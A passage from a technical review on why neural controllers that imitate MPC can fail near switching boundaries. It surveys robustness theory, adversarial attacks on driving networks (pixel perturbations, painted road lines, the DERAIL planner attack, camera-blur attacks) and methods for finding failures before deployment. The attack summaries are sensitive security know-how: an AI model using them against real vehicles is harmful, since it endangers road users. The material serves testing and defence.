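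A system with two state variables shows how the second combination can fail. The control $u$ lies between 0 and 1, and one step changes the state to

$$x_1^+=(1-u)\,x_1,\qquad x_2^+=u\sqrt{x_1^2+x_2^2}.$$

The controller plans two steps ahead. Each plan must end exactly at the origin, and the controller minimises the sum of squared distances from the origin along the way. If $x_1$ is not zero, the only plan that ends there is $u=1$ followed by $u=0$. If $x_1$ is zero, $u=0$ reaches the origin immediately and is optimal. From (1, 0), the controller therefore moves the system to (0, 1) and then to (0, 0).

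Now suppose that at (0, 1) the sensor reports $x_1=0.000001$. The controller acts as if two steps were needed and applies $u=1$, which leaves the system at (0, 1). If the sensor repeats the error at every step, the system never leaves. A smaller error would have the same effect, because the control law depends only on whether the reading is exactly zero. The lowest cost is also discontinuous at (0, 1), where it jumps from 1 to about 2 at neighboring points.

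Grimm and colleagues showed in *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust* (2004) that zero robustness requires both the control law and the value function to be discontinuous somewhere inside the feasible region, and that it cannot occur with a linear model and convex constraints. The ordinary left-or-right choice in the running example has a continuous value function, so it has some robustness. The version with a rough verge and a limited lateral speed might have none, because its value function jumps, but the jump alone does not prove this.

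### Conditions under which MPC is robust

Allan, Bates and colleagues (2016), in *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC*, proved that MPC can be robust even if both its control law and its value function jump. They assume that the model and costs are continuous and that the cost per step grows with the distance from the target. The controls have hard limits, but limits on the state are soft. Each plan must end in a region around the target where the final cost is below a fixed ceiling. A known backup controller must keep the state inside that region and, at each step, reduce the final cost by at least that step's cost.

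Rawlings gives a short version of the proof, which compares each new plan with the old one. After a step without disturbance, the controller could keep the rest of the old plan and add one backup action at the end. The total cost would then fall by at least the cost of the step just taken. For a fixed plan, the cost changes continuously with the starting state, even where the lowest cost over all plans jumps. A small disturbance $d$ therefore changes the old plan's cost only slightly, and the new plan is at least as good. This gives

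$$V(x^+)\le V(x)-\alpha(|x|)+\sigma(|d|),$$

where $\alpha$ is the progress made in one step and $\sigma$ is the effect of the disturbance, which vanishes as $d$ does. As long as progress outweighs the disturbance, the state keeps approaching the target.

The argument also requires the old plan to remain admissible after the disturbance. The backup controller moves states from the edge of the final region into its interior, which leaves some room for error. The two-variable example has none because its final region is a single point. From the reported state (0.000001, 1), the old plan's remaining action, $u=0$, misses the origin by a millionth. Pannocchia, Rawlings and Wright proved a related result for solvers that may not find the global optimum. When the state has hard limits, they must also assume that the set of feasible plans changes continuously near the current state.

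A controller can be robust without meeting all these conditions. In the $u$ and $u^3$ example, the plan must also end exactly at the origin. The cost jumps along the curve $x_2=x_1^3/9$. Allan and Rawlings found that after one control move, the state is always in a region that touches this curve only at the target. For positive $x_1$, that region lies on or above $x_2=x_1^3/4$. At $x_1=1$ the two curves are 0.14 apart vertically, so a small disturbance cannot carry the state across the jump. Near the target the gap closes, but the jump in cost also shrinks to zero.

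Because these theorems treat limits on the state as soft, a car could hit the obstacle, return to its path and still count as stable. They also prove that a controller tolerates small enough disturbances, but not how small those must be. The inequality suggests why more frequent decisions reduce the tolerance near a switching boundary. Each step makes less progress, but a reading on the wrong side of the boundary can still change the action by the full jump.

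The theorems about the expert also do not automatically extend to a network that copies it. The network's largest errors occur near the switching boundary and do not become small even with more training data, so they cannot be treated as a small disturbance.

### Errors that grow without any switch

A cloned controller can also fail far from any switching boundary. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that errors can grow exponentially even when the expert's actions don't jump.

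The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Both systems return to rest if left alone, and each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other. The demonstrations do not contain enough information to tell which system is real. Doing nothing would be stable in both, but it would not reproduce the expert's actions. Any smooth, deterministic imitator that copies the demonstrations well must therefore destabilise one of the two systems, where small errors multiply at every step.

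Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a difficult system of this kind. A network trained to minimize squared error made errors that grew strongly over time. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting value, did better, and executing four or eight of its actions before taking a new measurement helped further. Applying no control, or purely random control, gave larger errors at first, but because these errors did not accumulate, they eventually became smaller than those of every learned controller. If a system is unstable without control, exponential error growth can cause every method that learns only from recordings to fail.

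In the running example, by contrast, most cars avoid a collision because small differences grow. The expert steers cars on opposite sides of the line apart, and a steep network copies this, so a car near the line soon leaves the transition band. Reducing that growth would help with the failure that Simchowitz and colleagues describe but would make the obstacle problem worse. The AutoRally networks that crashed on an open track probably did so because of ordinary accumulated errors. Failure at a switching boundary would instead produce crashes clustered around one set of starting positions, with steering commands that belong to neither manoeuvre or keep reversing.

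### Whether learned policies cycle between manoeuvres

A policy that generates one of several recorded actions avoids averaging them, but it might choose left at one moment and right at the next. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) report similar behaviour in robot arms. They trained diffusion policies that received the two most recent camera frames and predicted 15 actions. The robot executed between 1 and 15 of these before the policy received updated frames.

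Policies trained on human demonstrations often failed to commit to one course of action when they replanned frequently. In a block-pushing task, the robot jittered between pushing a T-shaped block to the right and moving round to push it upwards, until time ran out. In a simulated kitchen, the robot arm approached a light switch, abruptly changed course towards a knob and collided.

Zeng and colleagues attribute most of these failures to information that the human had and the policy lacked. Two frames may not show how long the robot has been waiting or which of two plans it is following. The policy can then combine parts of different demonstrations into a loop that no single demonstration contains. For example, if one recording goes from A to B and another from B to A, each for a reason not visible in the images, a policy that receives only the current position may go back and forth between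 A and B. Executing several actions without replanning carries the robot out of loops shorter than that sequence.

The researchers tested this explanation by replacing the human demonstrations with ones from experts whose actions depended only on what the policy could observe. Replanning after every action then worked best or nearly best in all four simulated tasks. Frequent replanning alone therefore does not cause cycling. For a driving network, the closest parallel to the human demonstrators is an MPC expert that remembers which side it chose previously or warm-starts its solver.

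Zeng and colleagues found that a policy that had gone round a loop once would often repeat it many times. Drawing each choice at random should also make such cycling rare, since a long loop needs many unlucky draws in a row. To explain the repetition, they suggest that diffusion policies tend to learn steep functions of their input instead of the true range of recorded actions, so a robot that returns to nearly the same state makes nearly the same choice.

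They also ask whether having several valid manoeuvres could cause cycling even when nothing is hidden, and refer to Buridan's ass. They argue informally that a perfect learner with at least as much history as the expert would produce only paths the expert could have produced, so its paths would be smooth if every demonstration is smooth. A learner with less history still sees the last few frames, which is enough to reproduce smoothness over that short time. In the running example, two frames show which way the car is moving, so if no demonstration reverses, a perfect learner would not reverse either.

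This argument rules out jitter more convincingly than slow cycling, because a car that steers gently left for one second and gently right for the next still follows a smooth path. A policy with a few frames of memory could produce such a path if the recordings contain these reversals. The argument also assumes perfect learning, and Zeng and colleagues leave the effect of learning errors to future work. Their robots could often hesitate until a time limit ended the attempt, but a car moving forward at constant speed reaches the obstacle before such a limit.

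## Evidence from attacks on camera-based driving networks

The damage an attacker can do by altering a car's camera image depends on how far the change moves the network's estimate of the scene and how close that estimate already was to a switching boundary.

### Pixel sensitivity and distance to a boundary

Suppose the network in the running example first estimates the car's offset $\hat y=g(I)$ from an image $I$ and then computes the command $\pi(\hat y)$. A real end-to-end network seldom contains the offset as a single number, but the split is useful because it separates two causes of a wrong command. A small change $\Delta I$ in the image changes the command by about

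$$\pi'(\hat y)\;\nabla g(I)\cdot\Delta I.$$

The gradient $\nabla g$ is the pixel sensitivity, and it can be large anywhere on the road. The slope $\pi'$ is large only in a steep transition band, and a controller that selects a side has a jump instead of this slope.

For example, a car might be two seconds from the obstacle when an altered image shifts the estimate 5 centimetres to the right. Positive commands steer the car left.

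| True offset | Controller | Correct command (m/s) | Command under attack (m/s) | Change (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cm left | Any of those below | 0.300 | 0.325 | 0.025 |
| 2 cm left | Network with a band half-width of 0.1 m | 0.090 | −0.135 | 0.225 |
| 2 cm left | Selector | 0.490 | −0.485 | 0.975 |

The same image error changes the selector's output 39 times as much near the line as at 40 centimetres. But the output can also change by 0.225 metres per second far from the line, if the altered pixels move the estimate from 40 to 85 centimetres left. A large steering error is therefore not evidence of a nearby switching boundary.

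Wu, Yunas and colleagues (2021) produced large steering errors in a task that involved no choice between manoeuvres. In *Adversarial Driving*, they attacked a plain regression network trained on human driving to steer along a simulated road, with outputs between −1 and 1. Changing each pixel slightly in the direction that most affected the steering moved the output by 0.48 on average, and the car left the road within seconds. Random changes of the same size moved it by 0.002.

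The number of pixels probably explains most of that gap. If the output were a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values with weights of similar size, $n$ changes that all push the output in the same direction would add up to about $\sqrt n$ times the typical sum of $n$ random changes. The network's input has 153,600 values, so this factor would be 392, compared with the measured 239. A network's response to random camera noise is therefore a poor predictor of its response to a deliberate change.

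Sensitivity to image disturbances also varies along the route. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) searched for disturbances that would make a simulated aircraft leave the taxiway as a neural network steered it along the dashed centreline. The network was more susceptible in the gaps between dashes, perhaps because the image there contains less information about the aircraft's position.

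Attacks can also cause large errors in driving networks that take numbers instead of camera images. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) altered the inputs to three networks that predict a car's trajectory from 97 numbers describing the car, its lane and its neighbours. Two of the networks were behaviour-cloned. All three ran on a real car but did not steer it. Their average errors were below 0.08 metres on clean inputs, and under attack the error at the end of the predicted path reached about 8 metres. The attack could change every number by up to 0.05, whatever its unit. If lane curvature is measured in one over metres, a change of 0.05 can turn a straight road into a bend with a 20-metre radius, so some of the error may be a reasonable response to a very different road. Mohan and colleagues did not measure how close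 any of the inputs were to the point where the manoeuvre would change.

### Painted lines and right turns

An early study by Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019), *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, comes closer to showing a change of manoeuvre. They painted black lines on the road in the CARLA driving simulator and had a network trained on human driving handle bends and straights in closed loop. They searched automatically for the line positions and angles that did the most harm.

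Right turns were by far the most vulnerable to collisions. With the most effective search, 95 per cent of 600 runs through the right-hand bend had a collision, compared with 7.5 per cent on the straight and none in the left-hand bend, where the car nearly always strayed into the opposite lane instead. The search selected patterns for the damage they did, so these figures do not measure the risk from a random skid mark.

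Boloor and colleagues suspect that the network treated the painted lines as a kerb and turned away from them. In one right turn, the network's steering was +0.58 without the lines and −0.18 with them, where negative means left. The researchers traced the network's strongest activity back to the image and found that it came from the painted lines instead of the double yellow line in the middle of the road. This activity looked much like the activity in an ordinary left turn, where the kerb dominates the image and the network steers at −0.24.

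This image error replaces one manoeuvre's action with another's. It differs from the obstacle in mid-road because the right turn was the only correct action and the car was not near a state where two manoeuvres were equally good. The attack therefore had to shift the network's estimate to a different kind of scene.

Boloor and colleagues also looked for lines that would make the car take the wrong exit at a junction without a collision or other infraction. When the car should have turned right, they made it go straight on in 26 per cent of attempts but turn left in only 1.4 per cent. When it should have gone straight on, they never made it turn left. Some manoeuvres are evidently much easier to exchange than others, but they did not relate this to a measured distance between the manoeuvres.

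### Score margins

For a planner that scores candidate paths and drives the best one, the distance to a switch has an exact form. Let $s_k$ be the score of candidate $k$, let $a$ be the candidate with the highest score, and let $\delta_k$ be the change in each score after someone alters the image. Candidate $b$ overtakes $a$ when

$$\delta_b-\delta_a> s_a-s_b.$$

If two paths score 0.62 and 0.61, lowering the first score by 0.006 and raising the second by 0.006 makes the car switch entirely to the second path. Raising both scores by 0.3 does not change the choice. *From Proxy Learning to Driving Decisions* (2026) concludes that a changed score is evidence of a changed decision only when compared with the margin, the best candidate's lead over the runner-up. If no score moves by more than $r$, the decision cannot change when the margin is above $2r$. With a smaller margin, a change is possible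 but not certain, since the scores may move together.

*A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves a similar result for optimal decisions in general. A small error in the values of the actions can change the best action only where those values are close.

Such gaps can be very common in MPC. In *ZipDrift* (2026), an MPC expert had to steer a car past an opponent on one side or the other. The expert had two distinct local solutions in 91 per cent of 800 situations, and their costs differed by less than 0.5 per cent in about half of those. In the running example, a gap of 0.5 per cent would put the car about a millimetre from the centre line. Half of the situations in *ZipDrift* are very unlikely to be that close to a boundary, so the cost difference in *ZipDrift* probably grows more slowly with position. A small margin in cost or score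 means that a small error in the scores can cause a flip, but it doesn't tell us how far the car would have to move to cause the same flip.

### DERAIL: attacks on planners that score candidate paths

*Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) presents DERAIL, an attack built around this weakness, and tests it on four planners. Each planner scores a fixed set of candidate paths from camera images and outputs the best one, with no safety check afterwards. DiffusionDrive has 20 candidates and adjusts them to the scene in two steps before choosing. The other three planners are versions of GTRS with between 4,096 and 16,384 candidates. Two of them, GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense, also score each path for predicted collisions and departures from the road.

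The attacker had full access to each planner's weights (a white-box attack) and could change each pixel of the front camera image by about 3 per cent of its range. DERAIL looks for changes that push the planned path towards fast forward motion, the road's edges or sudden braking. Bouzidi and colleagues compared it with three attacks of the same strength but with more general aims: raising the planner's training error, distorting its image features, or disrupting the denoising steps that diffusion planners use.

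The tests ran on NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded city driving. Its score combines safety, progress and comfort, and falls to zero if the planned path causes a collision or leaves the road.

| Planner | Candidate paths | Collisions, clean images | Collisions, most harmful comparison attack | Collisions, DERAIL | Score drop, DERAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 20 | 1.0% | 21.0% | 38.4% | 60.0% |
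| GTRS-DP | 4,096 | 11.3% | 29.8% | 50.7% | 80.1% |
| GTRS-Aug | 8,192 | 9.5% | 30.8% | 45.0% | 72.9% |
| GTRS-Dense | 16,384 | 7.9% | 8.0% | 25.8% | 39.8% |

Of GTRS-DP's paths, 60.4 per cent left the road, a figure the paper's conclusion mistakenly gives as the highest collision rate. The 100 per cent "attack success rate" for DERAIL means less than it seems to, because any fall in the score counts as a success. By that measure, a patch with a random pattern succeeded in 42 to 55 per cent of cases.

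The comparison attacks are the best evidence for the margin argument. Distorting DiffusionDrive's image features with the same pixel budget as DERAIL left the network's collision rate at 1.0 per cent, as one would expect if the scores shifted without changing their order. Bouzidi and colleagues also compared each attack's direction with the direction that most increases collisions. On two recorded drives, DERAIL's average alignment was 0.35 and 0.50, where 1 is perfect, while the attack on the denoising steps had an average alignment close to zero. Whether the change favours an unsafe path over the current one matters much more than how strongly it disturbs the network.

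The study does not show that small margins caused the collisions. Bouzidi and colleagues state that the margins are small in practice but report no measurements of them. They present a theorem that a large enough change in the image features is sufficient for a flip, but their proof only shows that a change of that size is necessary, because it gives only an upper limit on how far the scores can move. They also argue that a larger set of candidates contains more unsafe paths with scores close to the best one. Yet GTRS-Dense, which had the most candidates, had the fewest collisions under attack, while GTRS-Aug, with half as many candidates and the same kinds of safety score, had many more collisions.

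An attack can also change the path without changing the manoeuvre. It can alter DiffusionDrive's path without making it choose a different candidate, because the altered image also affects the steps that adjust the candidates. Among 16,384 candidates, many neighbours must be nearly identical, so a selector may move through a series of them almost as smoothly as a regression network changes its output. In a smaller test, removing the part of DERAIL that favours fast forward motion cut GTRS-Dense's collision rate from 49 to 18 per cent. Many of the collisions may therefore come from driving too fast in the same lane rather than from a switch between left and right. *From Proxy Learning to Driving Decisions* recommends recording the chosen candidate and its margin before and after each attack, which would help show whether the manoeuvre changed.

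### How far these results carry over to a moving car

All four planners learned from recorded driving, and two also learned from safety scores. None was trained to imitate MPC. An MPC expert's switching boundaries follow from its cost function and constraints, so there is no reason to expect a planner trained on something else to have the same margins.

NAVSIM also differs from closed-loop driving, although Bouzidi and colleagues describe its scoring as closed-loop. The planner receives the images for one moment and outputs one path. A simulated car then follows that path to its end without further input from the planner, while the other road users move as they did in the recording. On the road, the planner would soon choose again, which might correct a single flip or, under a continuing attack, add more flips. The reported collision rates could therefore be higher or lower than the rates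 in real driving.

Another study of DiffusionDrive suggests that good open-loop results may not carry over to closed-loop driving. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) retrained the planner on scenes in which other vehicles behave dangerously. Training on one set of scenes gave it the lowest collision rate in an open-loop test of such situations, but in closed loop it still collided in 38.8 per cent of runs, no better than before the retraining.

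The results for physical patches are weaker. Bouzidi and colleagues inserted a coloured patch into the recorded images, on the back or side of the nearest vehicle, but never printed one. Across all the recorded drives tested, the patch raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 1.3 to 13.6 per cent and GTRS-Aug's from 2.6 to 9.1 per cent. The collision rates of the other two networks rose by about 1 and 2 percentage points. Patches with random patterns made little difference, so the effect comes from the patch's design. But each patch was tested on the same scenes used to design it, which probably exaggerates the effect.

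An attacker without access to the planner would do even worse. Changes designed for DiffusionDrive had almost no effect on GTRS and vice versa, while changes designed for one version of GTRS had a modest effect on another.

### Sparse attacks in closed loop

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) ran the missing kind of test, in which the car keeps driving after each error. They had two driving networks, Transfuser and Interfuser, drive a 1,130-metre route through dense traffic in the CARLA simulator, making 20 decisions per second. The attacker could not inspect or query either network. One attack blurred the images, as sound waves can by disturbing a camera's stabiliser. Another added coloured strips like those from electromagnetic interference, and a third added faint patterns that object detectors mistake for objects. The laser scanner and other sensors kept working.

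The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each collision or traffic violation. For the blur, the results were:

| Images blurred | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74 |
| Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th | 18 | 26 |
| All | 0.1 | 1.5 |

When every 11th image was blurred, Transfuser received a bad image for 0.05 seconds roughly twice a second. It had two collisions, although its average distance from the lane centre was 0.22 metres, almost the same as without an attack. The car did not drift out of its lane, so a briefer error must have caused the collisions, such as a late reaction to another vehicle.

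A switching boundary like the one in the running example would not easily explain this. In that example, the expert moves the car about 25 centimetres further from the centre line in the half-second between two bad images, which is too far for an error of a few centimetres to reverse the choice again. Transfuser predicts its path by regression rather than by choosing among candidates, so severe failures can occur without a selector.

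Interfuser has a safety controller that limits its commands according to the objects and traffic rules it detects. Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's smaller losses to this controller. With every 11th image blurred, Interfuser ran one red light and hit nothing. The controller also slowed Interfuser so much that it ran out of time after 74 per cent of the route, even without an attack. The controller did not help when every image was blurred. The two networks also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the controller's effect.

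The other attacks gave irregular results. The strongest coloured strips stopped Transfuser almost at the start when they appeared in every image. They did no damage when they appeared in every 4th image, but lowered the score to 22 when they appeared in every 11th. Interfuser scored higher in three of its 18 attacked runs than in its clean run. Sahu and colleagues point out that one slightly different command can change the rest of a drive, including how other vehicles behave, but they used a single route and report no repeated runs. Transfuser scored below its clean run in 16 of 18 attacked runs, which is strong evidence that the attacks do harm, but the ranking of individual settings is much less certain.

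### No direct test on a network that copies MPC

There appears to be no published attack on a driving network trained to imitate MPC. Three studies come closest. Vu and colleagues drove a test vehicle with such a network to validate its accuracy and certified stability, but did not attack it. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues, 2025) used Lipschitz constants to bound how far a network can deviate from its MPC expert, and tested the approach on a simulated pendulum. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024) attacked a simulated four-legged robot's MPC controller, not a network trained to imitate it.

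The missing experiment would be easier with an MPC expert than with planners trained on human driving, because the MPC expert can evaluate its cost function for passing on either side from any position. Researchers could apply image changes of equal strength at many measured distances from the switching boundary and count the collisions as the car drives on. If the boundary matters as much as the theory suggests, collisions should cluster around it, and the cluster should widen as the image changes shift the network's estimate further. If collisions are just as common a metre away, ordinary pixel sensitivity is the larger problem.

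## How switching boundaries are found before deployment

If a fraction $p$ of the tested range leads to a collision, $n$ independent random tests will all pass with probability

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If the probability of a collision on each drive is $p=10^{-6}$, a developer who simulates $n=100{,}000$ drives has about a 90.5 per cent chance of seeing no collision. The developer would need to simulate about three million drives to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Yet a fleet of these cars that meets the situation a million times a day can expect about one collision a day.

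The fraction also depends on how the developer chooses the tests. If only one drive in a hundred has an obstacle ahead, $p$ is a hundred times smaller and the developer needs a hundred times as many drives.

### Bisecting between two manoeuvres

A targeted search is much faster, because the failing starts lie between starts that pass on opposite sides. It can proceed as follows:

1. Simulate drives until one start leads to a left pass and a nearby start leads to a right pass, with everything else in the scene unchanged.
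2. Place the car halfway between these two starts and simulate the whole drive in closed loop.
3. Record which side the car passes on and its smallest clearance, with a negative number for a collision.
4. If the car passes safely, replace the old start that led to the same side with the new one, and return to step 2.
5. Stop at a collision, or when the two starts are closer together than any difference that matters on the road.

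For example, the model network, with a band half-width of 0.3 metres, might steer a car that is two seconds from the obstacle and can move sideways at up to 2 metres per second. If the first two starts are 40 centimetres left and 60 centimetres right of the centre line, the first six midpoints are 10 centimetres right, 15 left, 2.5 left, 3.75 right, 0.63 right and 0.94 left. The car passes safely from all of them. The seventh midpoint is 1.6 millimetres left of the line, and from there the car leaves the band too late and hits the obstacle 30 centimetres inside its edge.

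The table compares this search with random testing for three band widths. The last column applies whenever the search begins with two starting points that are a metre apart and lead to opposite sides.

| Half-width of the band (m) | Share of starts that fail | Chance that 1,000 random tests all pass | Most drives that bisection needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 6.8 million | over 99.9% | 22 |
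| 0.2 | 1 in 3,125 | 73% | 11 |
| 0.3 | 1 in 195 | 0.6% | 7 |

Bisection works so well here because the network is continuous and the car cannot stop, so there must be a collision between a left pass and a right pass. If the controller's slope never exceeds $L$, the failing strip is at least $2we^{-LT}$ wide. From two starts a distance $G$ apart, the search then needs at most about

$$\log_2\frac{G}{2w}+\frac{LT}{\ln 2}$$

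drives. With $L=4.5$ per second, $T=2$ seconds and $G=1$ metre, that is 12 drives, while random testing may need $e^{LT}$, or about 8,100, on average. A steeper network makes the search only slightly longer, but it can make random testing hopeless.

If the controller selects a side, the search may close in on the boundary without finding a collision, because the car passes safely from both starts however close together they are. The developer then knows where the jump is and can repeat the drives there with sensor errors, which should include errors that persist and follow the car.

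Bisection needs a simulator that gives the same result every time, so any random traffic or sensor noise must stay fixed during the search. It also needs an initial pair of starts with different outcomes. A map of local slopes can suggest where to look for them, but it may miss a wide band. If both starts lead to a left pass, bisection never examines the space between them, even if some starts there fail.

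With more variables, the boundary may be a large surface, and each search finds only one point on it. Suppose the developer wants ten search lines along each direction of that surface. With four state variables, the surface has three dimensions, so the developer needs 1,000 lines, or roughly 20,000 drives at 20 drives per line. With ten variables, the developer needs a billion lines. One collision proves that the controller can fail, but estimating how often it will fail requires finding much more of the surface.

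### Published boundary searches

The dissertation *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (Mullins, 2018) develops a search for "performance boundaries", where a small change in the test scenario causes a large change in the vehicle's behaviour. In one example, a vehicle must reach a goal and then return to a recovery point, and the tester varies the position of one obstacle. The four possible outcomes depend on which of the two points the vehicle reaches. Moving the obstacle slightly can change the vehicle's route and make it miss the goal.

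The method runs a batch of simulations and fits a statistical model to the results. It then chooses the next batch from regions where the model predicts a boundary. Finally, it groups the runs by outcome and returns pairs of nearly identical scenarios with different outcomes. Unlike bisection, it does not need a starting pair, and it can search for several kinds of boundary at once.

Mullins's software became part of a tool that naval test facilities use for unmanned underwater vehicles. The team also tested five of the boundaries it found on the water, including one between completing the mission and aborting it. In simulations with random currents and navigation errors, small errors in the vehicle's estimated position could greatly change when it decided to return home. Under these conditions, a boundary becomes a zone where repeated runs of the same scenario end differently, so one run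 per scenario is not enough. The vehicles ran conventional decision software, so these results do not show how a cloned network behaves at its boundaries.

Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, applied a similar idea to a cloned driving network. The network steered a simulated car from camera images and had learned from the simulator's autopilot, which calculates the best steering angle from the exact road geometry. Their tool, DeepJanus, searches for pairs of similar roads where the car stays in its lane on one and leaves it on the other. It repeatedly shifts the points that define the roads' curves and keeps the pairs that do best on two scores. The first favors pairs whose roads are close to each other but unlike the pairs already found. The second is the product of the car's smallest margins to the lane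 edge on the two roads, which is negative only if the car leaves the lane on exactly one of them.

Riccio and Tonella tested two versions of the network, one trained on 30 varied roads and the other on a single wavy road. They checked the roads where each version failed against American design guidelines, which require a bend radius of at least 47 feet at the car's speed of 15 miles per hour. Only 1 of the 142 failing roads for the network trained on varied roads met the guidelines, by less than half a foot. For the network trained on a single road, 56 of 229 met them. The method can therefore distinguish a network that fails on ordinary roads from one that fails mostly on unrealistic ones.

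These failures need not involve a switch of manoeuvre, since a car may drift gradually further out as a bend tightens until it crosses the line. DeepJanus also varied the shape of the road rather than the car's starting position, and its roads had no obstacles. To adapt it to the obstacle in mid-road, one could replace the lane margin with the car's signed offset from the obstacle's centre as it passes. The product of the two scenarios' offsets would then be negative when the car passes on the left in one and on the right in the other.

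### Working backwards from the failures

Another approach calculates the whole set of starting states that lead to failure. Let $l(x)$ be the distance from state $x$ to the nearest unsafe state, negative if $x$ is itself unsafe. Let $m(x,t)$ be the smallest such distance that the vehicle will reach between time $t$ and a final time $T$. The calculation starts from $m(x,T)=l(x)$ and works backwards in time:

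$$m(x,t)=\min\Bigl\{\,l(x),\;\; m\bigl(x+\Delta t\,f(x,\pi(x)),\;t+\Delta t\bigr)\Bigr\}.$$

Here $f$ is the rate at which the state changes. The states with $m\le 0$ at the start form the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which the controller will take the vehicle into an unsafe state by time $T$.

With a camera network, there is no formula for $\pi(x)$, because no formula gives the image that the camera will see. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, used a photorealistic simulator instead. They rendered the image at each point on a grid of states and stored the controller's command for that image. The backward calculation then used the stored commands, so they did not have to render new images for every simulated drive.

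The main example was an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. A network estimated its sideways position and heading from a wing camera, and a simple formula converted these estimates into steering. The aircraft failed if it left the runway by moving 10 metres or more from the centreline. The grid had 101 values each for sideways position, distance along the runway and heading, which gave about a million images. The whole analysis took about 6.5 hours, compared with an estimated 67.5 days to simulate a separate drive from every grid point.

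Chakraborty and Bansal also calculated the failure set for a perfect position estimate. This showed which failures came from the network. Many of these occurred near the runway's edge, where little of the runway was in the camera's view. The failure set was larger on the right of the centreline than on the left, because the camera was on the right wing and had a narrower view when the aircraft was on that side.

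A painted marking at the side of the runway caused another failure. In the morning, the network misidentified it as the centreline and the aircraft followed it off the runway. From the same start, the aircraft taxied safely when the researchers covered the marking in the images, and also at night, when the marking was too dark to see. From some other starts, the aircraft failed at night because the network could not detect the real centreline. A random search needed 145 simulations on average to find one case of the marking failure, so it is far more common than the one-in-a-million failures above.

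The grid was too coarse to find a thin failing strip directly. Its points were 22 centimetres apart across the runway, while the strips in the table above are between 0.0003 and 10 millimetres wide. But bisection can start from pairs of neighbouring grid points whose stored commands lead to opposite manoeuvres. Computing time rises quickly as grids get finer. For an indoor robot with five state variables, Chakraborty and Bansal needed 6.5 days, even with only 21 grid values for three of the variables.

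### Training a monitor on the failures

In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) extended the taxiing analysis to five runways, three times of day and two cloud conditions. They replaced the grid with a neural network trained to satisfy the backward equation. They then used its output to label camera images automatically as safe or unsafe, depending on whether the aircraft would later leave the runway.

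The researchers trained a classifier as a monitor on 240,000 labelled images from three runways, taken in the morning and at night. They tested it on images from all five runways, taken in the evening. They set the alarm threshold with conformal prediction, using a separate collection of unsafe images. If new images come from the same distribution, the monitor should catch at least 99.5 per cent of the unsafe ones.

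| Alarm threshold | Unsafe images caught | All images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (0.5) | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| Set by conformal prediction | 99.2% | 89.8% |
| Reset with images from the test conditions | 99.5% | 87.3% |

The guarantee did not quite hold in the second row because the evening images and two of the runways were new. The stricter threshold also caused more false alarms. On one of the new runways, overall accuracy fell from about 83 to 71 per cent.

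Labels based on the whole drive were more useful than labels based on the network's immediate error. Some large errors were harmless because the controller corrected them later, while some small ones led the aircraft off the runway. Chakraborty and colleagues also tried raising the alarm when the estimates of five separately trained networks differed, but this missed some unsafe states in which all five gave the same wrong estimate.

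The monitor's mistakes were concentrated at the edge of the failure set, where nearly identical images have opposite labels. This is a serious weakness near a switching boundary, because if only a strip a few millimetres wide leads to a collision, the monitor probably cannot recognise it and would have to raise the alarm over a much wider area. In the taxiing task, slowing the aircraft whenever the monitor raised an alarm reduced the failure set from 25.75 to 14.83 per cent of the states examined.

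### Training and checking networks by proof

Formal verification aims to prove that a controller is safe from every state in a given set. Sun and Shoukry (2021), in *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, compared this approach with ordinary imitation of an MPC expert. Their simulated robot moved at constant speed among obstacles, and its state was its position and heading. They trained three conventional networks on the expert's actions: one with two layers of 10 neurons, one with two layers of 64, and one with three layers of 128. All three were unsafe from some starting states, so the larger networks did not remove the problem. How common it was is unknown, because they do not report how many starting states they tried. They also do not report whether the unsafe ones lay near a switching boundary.

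An alternative method restricts the network during training. It divides the state space into cells (552 in one test environment) and the possible linear control formulas into 160 groups. For each cell and group, a reachability tool calculates everywhere the robot could be after one step. The method discards the groups that could lead to an obstacle or to a cell with no safe options left. It then trains a network with four hidden neurons for each remaining cell and adjusts the network's last layer so that all its linear formulas belong to a safe group.

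Step functions select the network for the current cell, so the combined controller's output can jump at the border between two cells. The proof that a continuous controller must fail therefore does not apply to it. With the combined controller, the robot avoided every obstacle from the starting positions where the conventional networks had failed.

The guarantee applies only to starting states in cells that have a safe option, and it depends on an accurate model and state measurement. In a test on a small real vehicle, a motion-capture system measured the state and the calculation allowed for a limited model error. The amount of computation also rises steeply with the number of state variables. In a simple test system, going from two variables to ten increased the number of cells from 69 to 17,664 and the time to connect them from 0.7 seconds to 2.7 hours.

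Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, started with a safety rule instead of a network. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. They used it to prove that a car in a single lane will never hit the car ahead if it follows the rule, however long the trip. The rule requires that

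$$x_1+\frac{v_1^2}{2a_1}+c<x_2+\frac{v_2^2}{2a_2},$$

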